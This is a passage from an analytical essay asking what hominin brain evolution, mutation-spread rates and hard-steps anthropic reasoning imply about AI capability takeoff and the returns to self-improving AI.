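*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, puts more emphasis on size. It says that the main difference in gross anatomy is that human brains are three or four times larger, and that humans run "a larger and slightly upgraded version of the same hardware". The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because small changes in wiring can matter a great deal without being visible in gross anatomy. But they suggest different things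 about AI. If size accounts for most of the difference in intelligence, a developer might get a jump by enlarging an existing program. Enlarging the wrong program might achieve very little if the difference comes mostly from algorithms. The page leaves the question open, and allows that AI may instead need a new architecture and a decade of research.

Another difficulty is that a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, so evolution could have stopped enlarging the brain even if larger brains would have been far more intelligent. Yudkowsky accepts that this could explain why no one has a head three times the normal size. But he doubts that ordinary heads are at the limit, since some people have much larger heads than average and their mothers survived. Neanderthals also had slightly larger brains than people do today. He concludes that there has been no strong recent selection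 for larger brains. This could be because extra neurons would not have made people much smarter, or because they would have, but being smarter no longer led to more children. For the second possibility, he gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people ever, who had one child.

Comparing living people does not settle the question. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ, so differences in size account for about 9% of the variation in scores. Some of that 9% may be due to childhood nutrition or disease, which could affect both brain size and IQ. He draws two modest conclusions. A brain 25% larger than average does not produce superintelligence, because some people have such brains and are not superintelligent. And von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person, apparently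 without a brain twice the size.

So the record doesn't show how much a given increase in hardware raises intelligence. Yudkowsky himself thinks it is pointless to use the growth of computing power alone to predict when AI will arrive, because every improvement in algorithms changes what a given amount of computing can do.

### Costs that rise only above the human level

One could reply that hominin brains covered only the early part of an exponential curve, where gains in intelligence take little extra hardware, and nothing so far rules this out. This version of the argument is reconstructed from remarks scattered through online debates about self-improving AI. In one of the closest, a commenter on *evidence on recursive self improvement from current ml* writes that returns are "almost definitely not consistent across scales" and that the range worth knowing about starts at the human level.

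Suppose, for example, that a brain with intelligence I, measured on some scale, needs 100 + 2<sup>I</sup> units of hardware. Any working brain of this kind needs the 100 units, and the rest doubles with each one-point increase in I.

| Intelligence (I) | Hardware needed | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | |
| 5 | 132 | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 1,124 | 8.5 times |
| 15 | 32,868 | 29 times |
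| 20 | 1,048,676 | 32 times |

Each row adds five steps of intelligence. The first five steps multiply the total hardware by 1.3, and the next five multiply it by 8.5. Anybody who saw only the first two rows would think that hardware hardly mattered, even though the part of the hardware used for intelligence had been doubling with every step from the beginning.

The hominin record has the same limitation, because it covers less than two doublings of brain size, and many different curves relating brain size to intelligence fit both chimpanzees and humans. In the next table, a chimpanzee's brain size is 1 and a human's is 3.3. The last two columns show the hardware needed for another gain in intelligence as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans.

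| How hardware rises with intelligence | Chimpanzee | Human | After another equal gain | Increase over a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.7 times |
| By the same factor each time | 1 | 3.3 | 10.9 | 3.3 times |
| As in the invented example | 1 | 3.3 | about 540 | about 160 times |

All three curves fit the two brains perfectly, yet their predictions for the next gain differ by a factor of almost a hundred. Fossils of intermediate species would help only if we knew how intelligent each species was, and we can't tell that from a skull. The curves also leave out improvements in algorithms, which makes it even harder to work out how much hardware a gain in intelligence requires.

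Complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, offers a reason to expect a steep curve. A problem with 30 yes-or-no choices has about a billion possible answers, and each added choice doubles that number, so a computer that tries them all must be twice as fast to solve a problem with 31 choices in the same time. For some important problems, no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case, and many researchers suspect that none exists. If intelligence consists largely of solving such problems, better algorithms might delay the steep part of the curve but could not remove it.

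But people seldom need the perfect answer to the worst case, and a better method can put off the steep rise in difficulty for a very long time. In 1977 the inventors of a new code challenged readers to break it by factoring a 129-digit number, a task then estimated to take quadrillions of years. Volunteers did it in 1994 with better algorithms and many ordinary computers. Factoring larger numbers is still hard, so the steep rise was real, but it was a poor guide to what people could do within 20 years.

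Yudkowsky answers more directly that there is no known reason for building intelligence to become much harder "just after accessing human equivalence". It would be an odd coincidence if that happened at exactly the level our species has reached. He also sees plenty of room for improvement beyond human intelligence. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and people play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot tigers.

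The appeal to coincidence is a good argument against a sudden bend but a weaker one against a smooth curve. The invented example has no bend anywhere. Its fixed part gradually matters less as the doubling part grows. Human brains also stopped getting larger at about this size. That might be because further growth would have taken too many resources, though it might equally be an accident of the human pelvis.

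The Jevons argument counts somewhat against the invented curve. If reproductive success rose in proportion to I, better algorithms would have shrunk the brain, because it could have supplied the fixed 100 units with fewer neurons. The curve fits brains that grew because of better algorithms only if we also assume that each further step in intelligence raised reproductive success more than the last. This is plausible for a species that was also acquiring language and tools.

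Some evidence bears on intelligence just above the human level, but it is hard to use. Brains have shrunk since the Pleistocene, and Yudkowsky notes that better algorithms may recently have reduced the total resources the brain needs instead of increasing them, which would mean that returns on thinking or on brain size had diminished. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* argues that the laws of physics would constrain larger brains even if evolution or surgery removed the limit that birth places on head size. For example, signals take longer to cross a larger brain, and the long fibers that carry them take up space and use energy. These are good reasons to doubt that a brain made of neurons could keep growing efficiently, but they are much weaker evidence about computers, whose signals travel far faster and whose size isn't limited by birth.

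On the other side, *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that near Einstein's level, small changes in a brain can greatly increase what it can do. Einstein's brain was built much like anyone else's, yet he solved problems that had defeated everyone around him. However, the differences between people may be a poor guide to how hard it is to go beyond Einstein. Everybody carries harmful mutations, and some of those impair the brain. If Einstein simply carried fewer of them, his example shows how much a few faults can impair a human brain, but not that small additions would make one far more capable than his.

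None of this evidence shows that the hardware needed for further gains in intelligence rises steeply just above the human level, but it doesn't rule that out either. The brain record alone therefore gives no good reason to be confident that the next large gain would need little hardware.

### Does every doubling bring the same gain?

A bolder version of the exponential-cost view is that, almost everywhere, each doubling of resources brings roughly the same improvement, whether the resource is computing power, labour or neurons. Chess programs fit this rule over a wide range. Adding half a megabyte of memory to a home computer in the late 1980s made about as much difference to its owner as adding 2,048 megabytes did two decades later, because each upgrade doubled the total. A second day of programming makes a visible difference to a one-day project, but a 366th day makes no visible difference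 to a project that has already taken a year. Animals may follow the rule too, since roundworms have hundreds of neurons, insects many thousands and mammals millions or billions.

On this view, humans are an exception that needs explaining, because tripling the size of the brain should have brought less than two doublings' worth of improvement. The proposed explanation is that chimpanzees already had excellent vision, movement, memory for places and social understanding, and lacked only the ability to handle symbols. Adding this ability made the others far more useful. AI will supposedly not repeat the jump, because developers have worked on every promising ability at once and left no such gap.

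*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) is a partial check on the rule. It examines chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein structure prediction and the search for oil. In all five, computing power accounted for half or more of the improvement, even though each added unit had only a tiny effect. Its total effect was large because computing power has grown by between 38% and 145% a year since 1990. At those rates, it multiplies by between 25 and nearly 8,000 in a decade.

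This supports the idea that steady progress can take exponentially growing resources, but the study's estimate of the gains from computing power includes gains from the changes in algorithms needed to use it. Some Go programs of the 1990s gained nothing from faster computers because they relied on hand-written rules. Each doubling of computing power brought a steady gain only after programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games. The rule therefore describes progress after somebody has found an algorithm that can use more hardware, whereas the hominin jump may have been more like finding such an algorithm.

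The explanation of the human exception also has a weakness, because it relies on hindsight. Chimpanzees were well adapted to their lives, and before humans existed they would not have looked like animals with a part missing. AI may likewise have gaps that nobody will recognise until someone fills them. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests long-term memory and continuous learning as candidates, and says that an AI could improve abruptly once developers supplied whichever piece was holding it back. The essay doesn't show that either is the missing piece. But if lopsidedness caused the human jump, that is a reason to look for it in AI, and AI systems have long been very good at some things and poor at others.

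People can also list many cases that fit a rule like this while paying less attention to those that don't. Whether nuclear weapons were a jump, for example, depends on the measure. Nuclear explosives released about a million times more energy per kilogram than chemical ones. The rule survives this example only if one counts deaths in the first raids instead, because the firebombing of Tokyo killed about as many people as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

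### A scale for effective intelligence

No agreed scale of intelligence covers chimpanzees, humans and AI, and an "equal step" in intelligence has no meaning without one. This problem affects every argument about how much hardware a gain in intelligence needs, including the claim that the human jump was large.

Chess ratings show how much the choice of measure matters. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score ten times as much as the weaker one. If each doubling of hardware adds 60 rating points, the hardware needed grows exponentially with the rating. But four times the hardware adds 120 points, which doubles the program's odds against a fixed opponent, so the odds rise with the square root of the hardware. For the same program, returns still diminish when measured by odds, but much more slowly.

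We can rewrite the invented example in the same way by replacing I with a new score J, equal to 2<sup>I</sup>. The hardware needed is then 100 + J, which is a straight line, even though the machines are the same. Any curve that keeps rising can be straightened by relabelling the scale. The claim that the hardware needed grows exponentially with intelligence therefore has a definite meaning only once someone has said what the intelligence scale measures.

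Even with an agreed number for each species, the relative size of the human jump depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. Common estimates of the encephalization quotient, which measures brain size adjusted for body size, are about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The difference between chimpanzees and humans is 5 points, larger than the 2 points between mice and chimpanzees. But the ratio is smaller, because humans score 3 times as high as chimpanzees, while chimpanzees score 5 times as high as mice.

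AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a technological jump by the number of years the previous trend would have needed to produce the same improvement. By this measure, a jump in computer chess in 2007 was worth a little over five years of earlier progress. This makes jumps on different scales comparable, but someone still has to choose the scale on which to draw the trend, and there is no series of test scores for hominins. AI Impacts considers the argument from brain size weak at present. It says further research could change this by showing which mental abilities differ radically between people and apes, how much of human success comes from individual ability, and how brain size relates quantitatively to particular skills.

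For AI takeoff, the best scale would probably measure something with consequences, such as how much useful research a system can do in a year. Chimpanzees and all other non-human animals score zero on that scale, so the ratio between humans and chimpanzees is infinite, and comparing the two species doesn't help in drawing a curve of capability against hardware. The brain record can support a rough statement that people, with a few times the hardware, can do a great deal that chimpanzees can't, but it can't support an exponent for that curve.

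### A small addition to a large brain

The factor of three also doesn't include the hardware that was already there. Human intelligence took a modest addition to an ape's brain, but an ape's brain is already very large. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a chimpanzee has about 27 billion. The worm is not an ancestor of the chimpanzee, but to give an idea of scale, it takes about 26 doublings to get from its nervous system to a chimpanzee's brain, and fewer than two more to get to a human's.

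Some of that earlier hardware may have been necessary for the later algorithms to evolve. Yudkowsky makes this point in a footnote by imagining hominins limited to brains the size of a spider's. A better algorithm would have helped them less because it would have had so few neurons to run on. A mutation with half the advantage takes twice as long to spread and is half as likely to spread at all. If the advantage were a thousand times smaller, the mutation would usually be lost, and the improvement would never evolve. He compares this to an innovation that costs a company a million dollars and makes everything it does 1% better, which is worth buying if the company is worth a billion dollars but not if it is worth ten million.

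This matters more for predicting when AI will reach the human level than for predicting what happens afterwards. A developer starting from nothing can't count on reaching that level by tripling a small amount of hardware. But a takeoff by definition starts with an AI at about the human level, so its developers have already supplied whatever base of hardware it needs. They could then be in the position of the early hominins, with a lot of hardware in place and large gains available from a little more. They could also have reached the point where the rising amount of hardware needed for further gains is no longer small compared with that base.

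AI Impacts raises a further doubt about a jump from hardware alone. If adding hardware were a cheap way to get much better AI, developers would have noticed long before their systems reached the human level, and would already be using as much as they could afford. No large, cheap gain would then be left, unless something such as a new algorithm suddenly made extra hardware more useful. Developers have certainly been willing to add hardware. Figures in If Anyone Builds It, partly unofficial, imply that OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in four years. That is ten doublings, compared with fewer than two between a chimpanzee and a human. Developers can choose to add hardware, but hominin brains could grow only as fast as mutations arose and spread, and only while each intermediate size was worth the extra food it required.

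## What does the pace of human evolution show about how hard each further gain is?

Brain size shows how much hardware intelligence required. In the hominin record, the main clue to how hard it was to find better designs is how long each improvement took. Yudkowsky bases his case against an "intelligence fizzle" on these intervals.

He puts *Australopithecus* 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, and *Homo erectus* 1.8 million years before *Homo sapiens*. If the later step had been ten times as hard, it should have lasted 32 million years. The intervals depend on which fossils mark the start of each species. If we count from the earliest *Australopithecus afarensis*, about 3.9 million years ago, the steps took 1.9 and 1.7 million years, so the later one still took no longer than the earlier one.

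One objection is that the gaps between three hand-picked species may not reflect gains in intelligence. Species names mark differences in bones, and *Homo sapiens* may have gained much less over *Homo erectus* than *Homo erectus* did over *Australopithecus*. Yudkowsky answers that throat shapes (which matter for speech), tools, campfires and brain growth all suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress, though he admits that he is hand-waving. Without a scale of ability for extinct species, this evidence can count against a tenfold slowdown but can't exclude a twofold one.

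### Time and selection pressure

If selection pressure on brains rose after *Homo erectus*, the later step may have needed far more selection than its length suggests, just as a job that takes half as long with twenty times the staff takes more work. Selection pressure is how strongly differences in a trait affect the number of surviving offspring. By Yudkowsky's dates, an 18-fold rise in pressure would be enough for the later step to have needed ten times as much selection as the earlier one.

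Yudkowsky thinks the selection pressure on hominin brains almost certainly rose. A contest between two humans is more likely to depend on who has the better brain than a contest between two scorpions, which compete partly through their armour. As hominins did more with their brains, their success depended more on how good those brains were. A species can undergo only a limited amount of selection in total, but selection can shift from one trait to another. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the pressure on brains grew a thousandfold, so that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took as much selection as all earlier brain evolution.

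The human brain looks like a larger chimpanzee brain rather than a new kind of brain. Yudkowsky doesn't think this counts against strong selection, because complicated machinery has to evolve in sequence. If mutation B helps only animals that already have mutation A, selection can't favor B much until A is common, and it can't favor a mutation C that needs both until both are common. Stronger selection shortens each step, but the steps still have to happen in order. A few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, which may be too few for a new organ however strong the selection was.

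### How quickly a useful mutation spreads

Yudkowsky's main reply comes from population genetics. Suppose animals with a new mutation leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as the rest. A single new copy then has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm.

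His example is a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000. It would take about 2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03 ≈ 875 generations to spread through the population, or some 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. It has only a 6% chance of spreading that far. Most such mutations disappear early, when so few animals carry them that a little bad luck can remove them all.

The size of the population makes little difference to the time. With 10,000 animals, the answer is still 614 generations. The size of the advantage matters much more:

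| Advantage (s) | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed | How many could spread one after another in 1.8 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 | about 82 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 | about 8 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million | none |

Mutations that don't depend on one another can spread at the same time, so the last column applies only to improvements that build on each other.

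Yudkowsky argues that brain evolution would have nearly stopped if brains had become so hard to improve that each new mutation gave its carriers a much smaller advantage. He therefore rejects the combination of claims that humans are only slightly more capable than chimpanzees, that an enormous amount of selection produced the difference, and that the advantage from each mutation was falling steeply. On his argument, anyone who believes in enormous selection should also believe that many worthwhile mutations spread and made humans vastly more intelligent than chimpanzees.

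This defense of steady returns depends on the possibility that the human jump took a great deal of selection in a short time. If it did, a developer who hopes to repeat the jump can't assume that a little effort will be enough.

The formula also measures a mutation's advantage in offspring rather than its effect on intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that the two can differ because of sexual selection. If everyone tries to mate with whoever seems cleverest, someone only slightly cleverer can have many more offspring. Competition between groups could have the same effect, since a band that is only slightly better at planning might take all of its neighbours' land. Successive mutations could then each give a 3% advantage while adding less and less to what a brain can do. An AI working on a scientific problem gets no such bonus for being slightly better than its rivals.

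The formula also omits the wait for a useful mutation to occur. Better brain designs might have become rarer without becoming less valuable, and a growing population, which produces more mutations, could have hidden some of that increasing rarity. Selection can also act on many existing genetic differences at once, shifting each a little, so the figure of 875 generations does not limit how fast the whole brain can evolve.

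Yudkowsky concludes that finding diminishing returns in the evidence takes a "baroque interpretation". That seems right about a severe slowdown, but a mild one would be easy to miss. Even a mild slowdown would be enough to matter for AI, because a process that builds on its own results is sensitive to small differences in how quickly returns fall.

### Why is there only one human species?

Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had diminished steeply, the leading species would have spent a very long time on the later, harder improvements while others caught up on the easier ones. Chimpanzees should have had time to acquire protolanguage, which has words but little grammar, while hominins slowly progressed from protolanguage to full syntax. He contrasts intelligence with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has left the others so far behind that it has the "poison niche" to itself.

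The world of 50,000 years ago fits his description of near-equals better than today's does. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours. Both they and the Denisovans, an Asian group known from DNA and a few fossils, interbred with modern humans. They are an imperfect test because they split from our line well under a million years ago and so inherited most of their abilities from the same ancestors. But if brains grew separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*, as Tattersall and colleagues believe, some of the similarity came from rivals improving in parallel.

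The Neanderthals' disappearance is weak evidence about returns. Under competitive exclusion, two species that live off the same limited resources can't share a territory indefinitely, and even a small lasting advantage lets one replace the other. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals extinct (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*). If modern humans did, they had some advantage, but it may have been slight or unrelated to brains.

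More generally, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) argue in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the first species to reach human-level intelligence takes over the niche of the dominant tool user and may prevent another such species from evolving. Most civilisations would then find no equally intelligent neighbouring species, however easy intelligence was to evolve. The comparison with poison therefore fails, because a poisonous frog doesn't stop a snake from becoming poisonous.

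The remaining case is chimpanzees, which have had as long as humans since the two lineages split and still have no protolanguage. This supports Yudkowsky's view only if selection favoured protolanguage in chimpanzees, which Christiano denies.

### From evolution's difficulty to engineers' difficulty

Even if we knew exactly how hard intelligence was to evolve, we would not know how hard it is to build. Yudkowsky proposes that, at any stage, the problem should be no harder for engineers than it was for natural selection. Selection can reach a design only if every intermediate form is useful. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are efficient but have evolved only a handful of times, including in ATP synthase, the molecule that makes most of a cell's fuel. Evolution can't easily reach a wheel through a series of useful half-wheels, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it.

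In a footnote, he asks us to imagine that every 2% improvement in car engines since the Model T had taken a thousand generations to be adopted, with only a 4% chance of being adopted at all. At that rate, evolution's lead of hundreds of millions of years looks less daunting.

He then supposes that engineers take eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, and says he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. Natural selection took over 500 million years to get from the first nervous systems to *Homo erectus*, and then 1.8 million to get to us, so the first stage took almost 300 times as long as the second. For the engineers, the first stage would be slightly shorter than the second. Their speed advantage over evolution would therefore have to shrink about three-hundredfold exactly when they reached the level of *Homo erectus*.

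The objection is that the inequality limits only the height of the engineers' curve, not its shape. Evolution could have found it very hard to reach *Homo erectus* and fairly easy to go the rest of the way, while engineers find both steps moderately easy and take about eighty years for each. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible but improbable, because nothing we have observed suggests such a convenient irregularity. He describes human intelligence as the icing on a chimpanzee cake, since the two species share most of their brain structures. It would be odd if engineers could build what the species share but not the small part that remains.

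This reply is convincing for an AI built like a brain. Yudkowsky himself notes that chess programs surpassed people by a method that didn't carry over to other tasks. If someone from the future told him that the second stage had taken as long as the first, he would infer that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like *Homo erectus*. An AI that gains abilities in a different order from animals has no clear position on evolution's curve, so the intervals between fossils are weak evidence about how long its next stage will take.

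Shulman and Bostrom point out another gap. To infer from the evolution of human-level intelligence that engineers will soon create it too, we need a premise about how good engineers are, and we can't get that premise from evolution. Anyone already confident enough in engineers to expect them to succeed soon doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

One way to avoid relying on human ingenuity would be to rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing this would take, assuming about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any time and a billion years of evolution simulated in one year. It would require at least 10<sup>31</sup> operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup>. By their reckoning, a century of the usual improvement in computers would not close the gap. A designed search could be much more efficient, since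 most natural selection is for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. But they can't say whether that would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>.

### We could only find ourselves where intelligence evolved

The argument so far has treated Earth as a typical planet. But even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, anyone who wondered about it would live on a planet where it had appeared. The mere fact that humans evolved therefore can't show that evolving them was easy. This is an observer selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation distort what we observe.

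The size of the correction depends on an unsettled question in probability theory, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people wake up in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. The question is how likely it is that the coin landed heads if you wake up in one of the first ten rooms.

- Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Everybody is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.
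- The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favors possibilities with more people in them. Tails started out 100 times as likely because it creates 100 times as many people, which exactly cancels the evidence from the room number. Heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption almost eliminates the worry about luck. If intelligence were easy to evolve, there would be vastly more observers like us, so our existence strongly suggests that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. Some people distrust this reasoning because it draws such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. By the same logic, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do.

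Under the self-sampling assumption the worry remains, so we need evidence that the selection effect couldn't have produced. Abilities that evolved more than once provide some, because observers need an ability to evolve only in their own line of ancestors. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved memory and tool use, and so did crows and elephants. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that getting from simple nervous systems to brains like these is probably not extraordinarily difficult.

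They add two reservations. Octopus or crow intelligence might depend on algorithms that can't be extended to the human level. Also, all these animals inherited their neurons from the same ancestor, so the lucky step might have been the evolution of neurons.

### Hard steps and locks

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He knew of no reason why the pace of evolution should match the life of a star, so he thought that intelligence probably takes, on average, either much less time to evolve than a star lasts or much more. If it took much less, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet, so Carter concluded that it takes much more, and that on nearly all planets the star dies before intelligence evolves. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats our late arrival as only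 weak evidence that life seldom develops into intelligence.

In Carter's model, the delay comes from a few hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the time available. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, compares the steps on a successful planet to five locks that someone must open by trial and error within an hour. The locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear about the attempt only if all five open in time. In one successful attempt, they took 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks opened much faster than the rest, but the other three took between 15 and 19 minutes each, even though the hardest takes a hundred times as long on average as the easiest of the three.

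This is because a very hard lock is about equally likely to open in any minute of the hour. Its difficulty determines how often it opens within the hour, but hardly affects when. In the attempts that succeed, the hard locks therefore open at random times, so the gaps between them and the time left at the end all have the same average length.

If intelligence depends on n hard steps, the chance of completing them within a time t is proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years, so humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%, of the planets that produce intelligence in time would have done so that early. With twenty steps, about 1% would. Watson (2008) gives a best guess of four hard steps and an upper limit of ten. Selection effects could therefore be hiding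 a few very lucky events, but not hundreds of small ones that sped up all of brain evolution.

### Were there any hard steps?

Mills and colleagues question whether hard steps are needed. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable, but an event can look unique for other reasons. The first organism to make a change may take over the niche and shut out later ones, or alter the environment so that the change can't happen again. Earlier lineages may also have made the same change and died out without leaving a trace.

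The amoeba *Paulinella*, one of their examples, captured photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago and turned them into permanent parts of its cell. The ancestors of algae and plants had independently done something very similar, and biologists long thought that was the only time it had happened. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with some 500,000 species of land plants. If three such species had died out a billion years ago, no palaeontologist could have identified their fossils as a second origin.

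They attribute humanity's late arrival to the slow build-up of oxygen in the air. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and the level didn't stay that high until about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. They offer this as an alternative to the hard-steps model, which they don't claim to have disproved. Future observations of distant planets could test their explanation.

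Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, replies that this leaves a coincidence unexplained. The major steps are spread roughly evenly through Earth's history, with gaps similar to the time that remains. Hard steps would explain this pattern, and he sees no reason for it without them. Oxygen also doesn't explain the whole delay, because the air has been good enough for people for 400 million years and *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years. The rest must be due to something else, whether luck, other environmental changes or the ordinary slowness of evolution.

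### The last few million years

Only the end of this history matters much for takeoff, and selection effects probably distort it least. With four hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the average gap is 1.1 billion years. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, and the probability that any particular gap is shorter than that is roughly 4 × 6 / 5,500, or 0.4%. Yudkowsky allows 50 million years between mouse-like ancestors and humans, and the probability of a gap shorter than that is about 4%. He therefore considers a hard step between *Australopithecus* and humans implausible, and one since the mouse-like ancestors improbable but not quite impossible.

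Yet Carter himself proposed that one of the hard steps was "the final breakthrough in cerebral development", and all the lists that Mills and colleagues surveyed include the origin of humans. The disagreement depends on when the wait for that step began. If only an ape could take it, the wait lasted a few million years, which is much too short for a hard step. If many other animals could also have taken it, evolution may have been waiting for hundreds of millions of years. The lucky event would then have to come near the end of that time, since observers appear soon after the last step is complete. In slides for a talk, Shulman lists a hard step from the level of chimpanzees, crows or octopuses to that of humans as one of three ways to interpret animal intelligence. His paper with Bostrom likewise allows for "at most one hard step" since the split from chimpanzees.

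The fossils make it less plausible that human intelligence came from a single lucky leap. Hominin brains grew over about two million years, apparently in more than one lineage, which looks more like ordinary selection than one very rare event. But the fossils can't rule out a lucky change in the brain's wiring.

Catastrophes complicate the estimate of 0.4%. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, add disasters that can undo a step, such as mass extinctions. Hard steps can then come in quick succession, because a long gap between steps makes it likely that a disaster will undo the earlier ones. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the steps also come faster towards the present. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall apply this to the last 500 million years, a much longer period than hominin evolution, but their result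 still weakens the assumption that a short interval can't contain a hard step.

A hard step further back in evolution would affect AI before takeoff rather than during it. In that case, Yudkowsky suggests, AI systems of many different designs might improve themselves for a while, then all get stuck at about the same level, somewhere below a mouse. The first system to get past that level might then advance easily. He adds that a step that was nearly impossible for evolution need not be hard for engineers, who could study real mice if other approaches failed. He also says he wouldn't have much confidence in advice based on such a complicated argument.

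## Does evolution say anything about minds that improve themselves?

Natural selection improved hominin brains. A more intelligent *Homo erectus* might raise more children, but it couldn't use its intelligence to redesign its own neurons or theirs. Good's intelligence explosion requires a loop in which better minds are also better at making minds. That loop never started in hominins, so in this sense an exponential phase had not begun. This is a different claim from saying that the hardware needed for intelligence rises steeply only above the human level.

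A sceptic can say that evolution isn't an example of takeoff, because a process without the feedback loop can't show how fast the feedback would run. Yudkowsky instead uses evolution as a baseline for what happens without the loop. In "Hard Takeoff" he argues that roughly constant selection pressure improved brains at a roughly steady or rising pace. If a mind used each gain to find the next, he expects that progress would either speed up dramatically or, if the gains didn't lead to further gains, stall.

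### What feedback does to growth

He uses bonds as a comparison. An investor who puts $1,000 into bonds at 5% and spends the interest collects $2,500 over 50 years and still has her $1,000. If she reinvests the interest instead, she ends up with almost $11,500.

Let y be a mind's ability and t the time in years. If something outside the mind improves it steadily, its ability grows in a straight line, y = mt, where m is a constant. If the mind improves itself, the rate at which its ability grows, dy/dt, is proportional to the ability it already has, so dy/dt = my. Ability then grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest, and if y starts at 1, it equals e<sup>mt</sup>.

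A mind with twice the ability may not improve exactly twice as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that economists usually allow for this by raising y to a power, so that dy/dt = my<sup>a</sup>. If a is 0.5, a mind needs four times the ability to improve twice as fast. If a is 2, a mind with twice the ability improves four times as fast. In this table, y starts at 1 and m is 0.1 a year.

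| a | y after 5 years | y after 10 years | Length of the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 1.50 | 2.00 | 10, 20 and 40 years |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 6.9 years each |
| 2 | 2.00 | infinite | 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years |

In the last row, y = 1 / (1 − 0.1t). This reaches 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9, and has no finite value at ten. Real abilities presumably can't become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. The first three rows differ by only about 10% after five years, and measurements of intelligence are rough, so early data might not show which curve a system was on.

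### What the hominin record can contribute

The exponent a combines two effects. Improvements may get harder to find as minds get better, and better minds may find them faster. If doubling a mind's ability makes the next improvement 2<sup>d</sup> times as hard to find, but also lets the mind do 2<sup>b</sup> times as much research in a year, then a = b − d.

Hominins did not work on improving their own brains, so their record is evidence only about d. If brains improved steadily under steady selection pressure, d was about zero. In that case a equals b, and a mind that did twice as much research whenever its ability doubled would improve exponentially. This part of Yudkowsky's inference is sound. We can't estimate b from fossils, though, because no hominin did this kind of research.

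Even the estimate of d is uncertain. If selection pressure on hominin brains rose, as Yudkowsky thought by 2013, steady progress means improvements were getting harder, and d was above zero. Whether progress was steady also depends on how intelligence is measured.

Economists make a similar subtraction when they model AI research. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the efficiency of its software lets twice as many AI researchers run. They duplicate some work, so their total output rises only 2<sup>λ</sup> times, where λ is at most 1. Each doubling also makes a further 1% gain in efficiency 2<sup>β</sup> times as hard, because the easiest ideas run out. The exponent is then 1 + λ − β, and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers can't estimate λ or β from fossil skulls, but they can try to measure both for AI.

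### Bottleneck or breakthrough

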